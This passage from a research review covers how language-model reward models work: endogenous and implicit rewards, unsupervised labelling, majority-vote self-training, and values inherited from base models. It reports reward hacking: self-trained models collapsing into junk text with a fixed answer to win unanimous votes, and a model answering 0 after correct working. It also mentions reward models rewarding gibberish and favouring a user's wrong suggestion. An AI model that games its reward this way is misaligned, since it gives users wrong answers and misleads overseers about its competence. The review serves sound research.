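Q(s, a) − α·log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α),

where the sum inside the logarithm runs over the vocabulary. This expression is α times the log-probability of the token that the expert wrote. A language model also computes a number for every token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula. Next-token prediction maximises the same quantity, so the logits are already a solution for Q.

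To find the reward for a single token, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the context that follows it, s′. With V(s) = α·log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), this gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α·log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When we add up the rewards for a whole answer, every V cancels except the one for the prompt:

r(x, y) = α·log π(y|x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks two answers by their total log-likelihood, with α as the typicality weight. In the example, "blue" scores 4.6α higher than "black".

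Li and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far a policy can fall short of the expert, with and without training on this reward. Let H be the length of an answer and ε the largest difference, over all contexts and tokens, between the model's log-probability and the expert's. For a model that only imitates, the bound grows with H²ε, because one bad token can lead to unfamiliar contexts and further mistakes. For a policy that maximises the endogenous reward, it grows with Hε. Because these are only upper bounds, the smaller one doesn't show that the policy trained on the reward will do better in practice.

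The guarantee also requires the training data to be near-optimal expert demonstrations, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states. If experts choose answers in the way the theory supposes, the true reward of an answer is α times its log-probability among experts, plus a constant for the prompt. The most common expert answer is then the best one by definition. That may be a fair approximation for carefully chosen demonstrations, but on the open web a sentence can also be common because people repeat a mistake. *LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the same derivation and describes the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data, but the equations support only the weaker claim that the reward is high for text that resembles the data.

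Maximising this reward alone makes the policy collapse onto the single most probable answer. A KL penalty only weakens this collapse. If the same base model supplies both the reward and the reference, the closed-form solution is π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β). When α equals β, the prior's hundred-to-one odds in favour of "blue" become ten thousand to one. Li and colleagues add that repeating the process would bring no further gain, because the trained policy is already optimal for the reward it contains.

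### How well the endogenous reward works

For their experiments, Li and colleagues changed the formula so that later tokens count less. In most tests, each token has 0.95 times the weight of the one before it, so the first 20 tokens of a long answer carry about 64% of the total weight. On RM-Bench, the factor is 0.93, with a minimum weight of 0.03.

With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Next-token training does not determine these terms, because adding the same number to every logit in a context changes V there without changing any probabilities. The experiments therefore test a score that is related but not identical to the log-likelihood, and the guarantee does not cover that score.

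The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for the endogenous reward, three trained reward models and a "Yes" probability from the same Qwen model.

| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
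| GRM, 8B | 62.4 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 88.1 | 48.4 | 67.4 |
| "Yes" probability, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any preference data of its own, which is impressive, but it leads Skywork by only 0.1 points, and that lead comes entirely from chat. On mathematics and code, it does worse than all three trained models. On the hard pairs, where style is misleading, it performs at chance, and the "Yes" probability from the same network does best.

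These results are also weak evidence about a raw language model prior, because the Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned. An instruction-tuned model's log-likelihood equals its base model's log-likelihood plus the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. The score therefore mixes typicality with whatever preferences Qwen's developers trained into the model, and the benchmark can't separate them.

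Prompting can change which answers are probable under the language model. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to judge as an academic would, the score agreed with 77% of preferences in academic data and 53% in entertainment data. With an entertainment instruction, it agreed with 30% of the academic preferences and 72% of the entertainment ones. So a developer who knows which unusual answers to look for can make them more probable by describing them in the prompt.

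Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the paper's example, the original model starts writing Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model gives a short, correct solution. Rewarding predictable text plausibly discourages such rambling, which may explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues did not compare this reward with one based on correct answers. They also warn that a model could reward itself for output that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful.

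### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

The log-ratio removes the prior's direct preference for typical text but has a different weakness. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a scoring head. They trained both from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and loss.

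Suppose a training pair has "black" as the preferred one-word answer and "blue" as the rejected one. Training an explicit reward model on this pair moves its head towards the hidden state of "black" and away from that of "blue". If the hidden state of "dark" resembles that of "black", the score of "dark" also rises.

For an implicit reward, the loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of "black" and "blue". The sum that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both words, so it cancels out and leaves only their two logits. If the hidden states stay fixed, training changes nothing specific to "dark" or "sunny", and the difference between their rewards remains zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified setting an implicit reward performs at chance on answers made of unseen tokens, while an explicit one can rank them correctly if the hidden states are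 well organised. With longer answers, raising the probability of one wording can even lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

One test of this used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. Four handwritten answers expressing agreement were the preferred ones, and four expressing disagreement were the rejected ones. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

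Larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all their weights. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
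| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code, so they are not always worse. Razin and colleagues leave open why. Their results do show that a reward can still depend on wording after the prior is subtracted. A correct answer can get the lower reward because its tokens differ from those in the training pairs.

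Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts an older explanation, that the implicit model has the harder job because it must learn both. The model can score correct answers δ above incorrect ones while raising the probability of a correct answer by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which may leave that probability tiny. Razin and colleagues then trained models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit model on 98.0%, yet the implicit model could not write a single correct route. On chat data, removing the reference model from the formula did not close the gap between implicit and explicit models, so the subtraction does not cause it.

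The main conclusions about explicit rewards also hold when the reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". This makes sense, because the model always scores the same word and has to represent the answer's meaning in its hidden state.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities a pretrained model assigns to verdicts to label a whole dataset without human judgements. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together, and a reward model can then learn from those labels.

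Their illustration has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. Opposite claims can't both be true, which leaves four possible labellings. If the model has already seen that honesty is the more harmless choice, it finds it easy to predict that writing correct code is too. A labelling that approves of honesty but also of cheating is harder to predict. ICM scores a labelled dataset D by

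U(D) = w·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and the weight w starts at 50.

Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves the set step by step. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and usually rejects it if U falls, accepting fewer such changes as the search goes on. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every pair in the chat dataset the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless.

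On school mathematics, Llama models trained on ICM's labels judged solutions correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy and training on human labels gave 65.5%. However, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels came from a majority of four, so the Alpaca result shows only that ICM beat noisy human labels.

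Wen and colleagues also added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. A better fit helps when that understanding is right, but it would also make a mistaken concept easier to learn.

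*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows the limit of ICM with a deliberately impossible task. ICM had to pick the better poem for an imagined reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, from pairs in which only one did. It did no better than guessing. Nothing in the task indicated the reader's preference, so no method without labels could have succeeded, but real preferences can be hidden in the same way. If a person's idea of a good poem differs from the one most salient to the pretrained model, ICM will produce coherent labels for the wrong idea.

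The most ambitious test used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. One assistant trained for 250,000 episodes against a reward model built from 5,000 pairs that ICM had labelled. Another trained against a reward model built from production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, whose standards for a good answer may overlap with Sonnet's.

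The gap was clearer between the reward models themselves. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the human-labelled reward model was more accurate on average than the ICM one. On two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, it got 66% right, while most of the others were near chance. On those sets, the human labels supplied information that the pretrained model could not work out from its own judgements.

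*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why the method works. It treats coherence, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours in different contexts, as a form of regularisation towards the pretrained model. A coherent set of behaviours has a short description under that model's prior, and the paper argues that this prior gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of any practical prior. The argument relies on pretrained models being the best available approximation to the process that generates the data, so it is stronger for concepts that people write about often and consistently than for those they rarely discuss.

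ICM still avoids the most direct form of typicality bias, because it scores how predictable the label is rather than the answer's wording. A strangely worded answer can therefore receive a favourable label, though Wen and colleagues did not test whether such answers do.

### Rewarding the majority answer

In mathematics, a simpler approach is to reward the answer the model gives most often. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The model then trained on these rewards, and the next vote used the updated model's answers.

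At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers, and the model's accuracy on three unseen competition sets roughly doubled. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write near-random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

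*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that, on a science question, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three other Qwen models declined sharply under majority-vote training, while a variant that also used rephrased questions stayed stable.

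A vote can also entrench an ordinary mistake. Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts at a problem and 15 in 40%, and the correct answer is 15. The vote rewards 12, and training makes 12 more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, this process pushes the probability of the model's most probable answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that rewards drawn from a model's own outputs sharpen its initial distribution, and that training on them succeeds at first but later collapses.

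A reward based on a model's own answers does not keep the policy near the model it started from. In the DAPO run, the KL divergence from the base model rose steeply as accuracy fell, despite a small KL penalty. The votes always came from the current model, so the reward changed as the policy changed. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model instead, training was stable and reached similar accuracy. Stopping early, with 1% of the problems held out as a labelled validation set, also worked. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably.

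### Why wrong votes can still help

The early gains on unseen problems are hard to explain if a vote only reinforces the answers a model already favors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains them by the effect of training on whole batches of problems. Each training step adds up the changes computed from 256 problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In the paper's measurements, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem came from that problem's own contribution.

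Suppose 64 of the 256 votes are wrong and each adds an error of one unit. The errors add up to about √64, or 8 units, if they point in unrelated directions, but to 64 units if they all point the same way. The useful parts of the update share a direction across problems, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors but not shared ones.

Wilson and colleagues measured this by scoring the same answers with different rewards and comparing each resulting update with the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two expected updates point in the same direction. The results below are for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

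| Reward | Answers scored wrongly | Cosine with correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Learned reward model (a 3-billion-parameter GRM) | – | 0.98 |
| Model's confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
| Model's confidence | – | 0.90 |
| Answer length | – | −0.42 |

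Random mistakes in a fifth of the labels did not damage the direction, but the same number of mistakes made by a shared rule nearly destroyed it. For majority votes, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

A confidence reward gives higher scores to answers in which the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on few options, so it favours the same kind of answer on every problem. On the Qwen models, the length-adjusted version stayed close to the correct direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the similarity dropped to between 0.76 and 0.79, an angle of about 40 degrees. The learned reward model deviated by only about 11 degrees, but the deviation was statistically clear.

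Majority-vote rewards produced a less accurate model than correct labels did, even though they matched the correct update at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for 20 steps and then had it answer each of 500 test problems 64 times. The share of problems on which the most common answer was correct rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 and 26 points, respectively. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting. It also corrected the majority answer on 13 of 66 difficult test problems that the original model's majority had gotten wrong.

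These runs were short, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyse the period after step 15, when the vote-trained model's outputs became much more random. They also note that Qwen models improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness, so it is risky to generalise from the many successes with Qwen. In their measurements, labels from the frozen base model gave much less of the correct update, but Shafayat and colleagues found that such labels trained a model about as well as fresh votes.

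Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when the same mistake affects many problems, as with widespread misconceptions. A bonus for typical text also affects many problems in the same way, because it favours the same kind of answer on every prompt. Larger batches average out accidental labelling errors but would not remove this bonus.

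## Values and tastes inherited from the base model

For most reward models, the starting weights are the only link to the base model. If the base model's leanings survive preference training, they can shift the reward in the same direction on many prompts. Accuracy on labelled pairs can easily fail to reveal this, because two reward models can match the labels equally often yet give their highest scores to quite different answers.

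### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted the tokens by score. This required about 128,000 answers for a reward model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. They call the method exhaustive token search, and it guarantees finding the highest- and lowest-scoring answers of one token.

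The search covered ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. Two were small GRMs from the same developer. The Gemma-based model gave top scores to words such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and the Llama-based model to "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code.

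Both GRMs gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect these scores come not from the base model but from the preference data, where such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers.

Across all ten reward models, the base model alone explains about 27% of the variation in how closely their token rankings agree. Adding leaderboard position to the analysis reduces the base model's coefficient to 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position. But the two are hard to separate in this sample, because three of the four Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th.

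### Common words score higher

Christian and colleagues also tested whether a word's score rises with its frequency in English. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a statistically significant positive slope. The last column shows the count after accounting for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a word is.

| Question | Frequency alone | Sentiment controlled |
|---|---|---|
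| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Positive words tend to be more common in English, and they also make better answers to a question about the best thing ever. This explains most of the effect of word frequency on the score for "best" and some of it for "greatest". For "worst", the same confounder should lower the scores of common words, because positive words are bad answers. Frequency still raised the score in eight models, which is the strongest evidence that the effect is real.

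They compare it to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen often. They suggest that base models' word statistics may carry over into the reward, but did not test this. Annotators who like familiar words could also produce the same slope.

Frequency in English is also different from typicality, which depends on the question. "The" is the most common word in English but a poor one-word answer. Christian and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models gave high next-token probabilities to words like "The" and "A", presumably because they so often begin a sentence. The reward models gave their highest scores to meaningful words instead. One of the Gemma GRM's top-scoring words was "sonder", which a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. So the frequency effect is a trend across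 the vocabulary, and rare words can still get the highest scores, which training pushes a policy towards.

### Freedom and love

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" could be a quirk of one question. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They again used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They took their word lists from psychologists, who distinguish *agency* (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "freedom") from *communion* (relationships with others, as in "love" or "friends").

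On questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing. The reversal suggests that the differences don't come from a general bias toward certain words, which would raise the score of a word like "freedom" on both kinds of question.

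The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one only about 61% of the time. The difference is easier to see at the top of the rankings. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based reward model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based one included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, but by more in the Gemma-based models.

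A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as answers to both "best" and "worst", which looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral value.

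### The same split in the base models

If these leanings come from the starting weights, the base models should have them too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns. The same split appeared and reversed on negative questions in the same way. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions showed it, so it predates any preference training.

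They also treated the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as an implicit reward, to see which words most distinguish Llama from Gemma without choosing the words beforehand. The plain log-ratio works badly for this, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Their remedy was to weight it by the average of the two probabilities, where p is Gemma's and q is Llama's:

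½(p + q)·(log q − log p).

Suppose a junk token has a probability of 10⁻¹² under Gemma and 10⁻⁸ under Llama, while "Freedom" has 0.1 and 0.4. The plain log-ratio is 9.2 for the junk token and 1.4 for "Freedom". After weighting, the junk token scores almost zero and "Freedom" scores 0.35. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered all ten.

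Of more than 85,000 tokens ranked for "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" was the one Llama favoured most relative to Gemma. "Love" was second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Some of that growth may reflect greater confidence, because the weighted score also rises when a model concentrates its probability on one answer.

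### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

The reward models on the leaderboard differ in size, data and training method as well as in base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. The data were either the 77,000 preference pairs in the Skywork collection or 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

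On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed the same. The words whose scores changed most were the ones we would expect if each reward model started with its base model's leaning. The Gemma reward model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama reward model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered it for "decision".

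The gap depended much more on the amount of data than on its source. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than the whole Skywork collection. This result is for one pair of values and one pair of base models.

A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion more strongly than the one built on Gemma. Training on Skywork did not narrow its gap to the others and may have widened it slightly. The gap remained even after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Christian and colleagues describe the Qwen runs as exploratory, and more data might have closed the gap.

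All these runs used LoRA, so the original weights stayed fixed. Training every weight might remove more of the inheritance, or remove it sooner. The experiments also don't show which reward model is wrong. A gap between them means that the labels did not fully determine the preference and the base model supplied the rest, but the labelers themselves may have favoured freedom, love, or neither.

### The gap in reward models that preserve language ability

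GRMs should be the most likely reward models to keep such leanings, because they train with a penalty that protects the hidden states they share with the base model. Christian and colleagues plotted a Llama-based and a Gemma-based GRM next to their own reward models. The two GRMs had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, about six times as many as the largest controlled run, and still showed what Christian and colleagues call a "striking" gap between agency and communion.

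This is the most direct evidence so far that anchoring a reward model also preserves values from its base model, but it is weak. The GRMs came from another team, with different data and settings, and had a final round of ordinary preference training on Skywork. There was no plain reward model trained on the same 630,000 preferences, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the penalty. The Qwen result shows that a gap can persist without one. Christian and colleagues call the anchoring explanation "conceivable" and ask for more targeted experiments.

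The experiment they ask for would involve training plain reward models and GRMs from both base models on the same large dataset, with several values of the penalty weight λ, and measuring the gap each time. If the penalty preserves values along with language ability, the gap should grow with λ.

The GRMs also provide some evidence that preserving language ability does not by itself make a reward favour probable text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, which starts from a meaningless string and swaps tokens to raise the score. On the Gemma GRM, "LOVE" alone scored 4.6 as an answer for the greatest thing ever, while "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. A longer search for the best thing ever produced a string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"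 A base model would assign such text a very low probability. Although the GRM may have inherited Gemma's preference for "love", it clearly gives high rewards to ungrammatical text.

### A preference for the base model's own writing

Whole answers give a more realistic test than single words. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different base models rank the answers. They did not control for answer quality, but comparing reward models grouped by base model does not require it. If Qwen's answers are better, every group should rank them higher, so any bias shows up as a difference between the groups.

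Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and for Tulu, a family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama. The effect was small but statistically significant. Preference data also affected the rankings, as reward models trained on data containing Tulu's answers ranked Tulu higher. But the base model's effect remained when Malik and colleagues compared reward models trained on data from the same source.

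Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained model, but reward models built on them differed in how highly they ranked Tulu's answers. At least part of the preference for Tulu's answers must therefore come from the later training that turned the pretrained model into an assistant, rather than from the original language model prior.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured familiarity with a model's style more finely in *One Bias After Another*. They computed each answer's log-likelihood per byte under one language model, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared, and subtracted the median log-likelihood per byte under nine others. This difference is high when an answer is unusually predictable to that one model. They correlated it with the rewards that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers.

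The correlations were weak on average, with absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12. Squaring them gives the share of variation in the reward ranks associated with familiarity, about 1%. For individual language models, Fein and colleagues report a share of 4–16%. The strongest correlation in their detailed results is 0.37, or about 14%.

| Reward model | Correlation with its own base model's style | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style | Average absolute correlation |
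|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | – | 0.18 | 0.10 |

All five reward models correlate most with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the base of none of them. If they simply favoured text that their own base model finds familiar, the first column of numbers would be the largest. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models whose answers fill the preference data, but this can't fully explain the result, because the DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Perhaps answers that Qwen2.5 finds unusually predictable also tend to be better. The study did not hold quality fixed, so some of the 1% may not be bias.

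Subtracting the median also limits what the measure can detect. It removes what the ten language models have in common, so text that is predictable to all of them scores near zero. A reward model could therefore have a strong bias towards typical text and show no correlation here. These figures measure only a preference for text to which one language model assigns a higher probability than the others typically do.

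### Inherited abilities

Reward models inherit skills as well as tastes from their base models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same two preference collections and reported the best result for each. The reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, while the one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times larger, scored 69.9. Qwen's models are themselves good at mathematics, and no choice of preference data had an effect comparable to that of the base model.

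Their Ties test comes close to measuring typicality bias. It uses questions with many equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. With the same preference data, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, compared with 76.4 for its instruction-tuned version and 87.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. How evenly a reward model scores "red" and "indigo" may therefore depend a good deal on its base model. But the test combines evenness with accuracy, and it doesn't measure whether the favoured colours are the more typical ones.

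### How much the inherited leanings matter

These effects are mostly small, and one-word answers may exaggerate them. Few people ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word, and the question has no correct answer, so little besides inherited leanings can determine the score. In a real answer about tax or chemistry, accuracy and clarity would presumably outweigh a slight preference for freedom. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* acknowledges that its longer searches were only a proof of concept. They were also run mainly on a Gemma-based reward model, so they provide little evidence about whether the split between Llama and Gemma also appears in paragraphs.

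However, comparing reward models with each other doesn't reveal any leaning they share. Christian, Kirk and colleagues also compared their ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The reward models agreed with each other much more than with the volunteers, with an average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models put it around 320th on average, and five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures. What the reward models have in common may come partly from learning about the world through text alone.

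Policy training can also amplify a small leaning. In KL-penalised training, the best policy depends on both the prior and the reward, and the base model can influence both. As a hypothetical example, suppose a Llama model makes "freedom" three times as probable as "love", and a reward model built on Llama scores it 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, so the trained policy writes "freedom" about eight times as often as "love". Christian and colleagues argue more generally that correcting the KL penalty alone deals with only half the problem.

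### More data, mixed base models and correction after training

More preference data is the remedy with the best evidence. It narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma in controlled runs, but it failed for Qwen at the amounts tested. It is also expensive, and it can only correct leanings that the labels bear on. For example, a hundred thousand comparisons of coding help may contain very little about freedom and love.

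Another option is to average reward models built on different base models. Opposite leanings would partly cancel out, as they would for a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on agency and communion, but leanings that all the models share would remain. The average would also depend on which models it includes, because adding a Qwen-based one would shift it towards communion.

A policy may also improve less in training when its reward model starts from a different base model. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine standard tests. The policy started at 54.1. Nine decent reward models from its own lineage, trained on matching prompts, raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than any of those nine, but raised the policy's average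 only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

The same three reward models were the best at picking the best of 16 answers, so they could clearly identify good answers. It is unknown why they trained a policy so poorly. Fein and colleagues suggest that a matched reward model's familiarity with the policy's style may be part of the reason. If so, the inherited taste helped on these tests. None of these studies trained a policy against a mixed ensemble, which might do better than a single mismatched reward model.

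Developers can also correct a reward model after training, without changing its weights. Fein and colleagues collect pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as a short and a long version of the same correct solution. They average the final hidden states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents the trait. Before the scoring head reads a hidden state h, they remove the part that lies along p:

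h_new = h − α·(pᵀh)·p,

where α here is the strength of the correction, usually 1, and not a typicality weight. With a linear head, the effect is easy to follow. If an answer's hidden state extends 3 units in the length direction and the head pays 0.5 points per unit, the correction takes away 1.5 points.

One test used school mathematics to measure how often a reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one. The AllenAI reward model chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was long-winded, because efforts to remove the usual bias towards length had gone too far. Correcting for this raised the long-winded figure to 75.5% and left the concise figure almost unchanged. The older DeBERTa model had the opposite problem, because it rewarded length. It was at chance when the correct solution was concise and chose correctly 83.7%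 of the time when it was long, a figure that fell to 46.6% after correction.

Hedging gave similar results. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the five reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the correction almost eliminated the drop. Applying several corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

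The method worked poorly on flattery. On one test set, it reduced how often a Skywork reward model favoured a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0% of cases. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed the reward model's own mistake, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement with a user who is right seems to lie along much the same direction as agreement with a user who is wrong.

Fein and colleagues argue that familiarity with a model's style is also too entangled with content for a simple correction, but their data are less clear-cut. A linear classifier could detect style only moderately well from the hidden states, and removing a single direction brought the classifier close to chance in four of the five reward models. This doesn't establish whether removing that direction would also remove the effect on the reward.

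In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activity tracks one of five surface features, such as length, bold text or exclamation marks, and fix them at their median values. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. It raised a Gemma-based GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 45.7% to 47.6%, but slightly lowered another reward model's accuracy.

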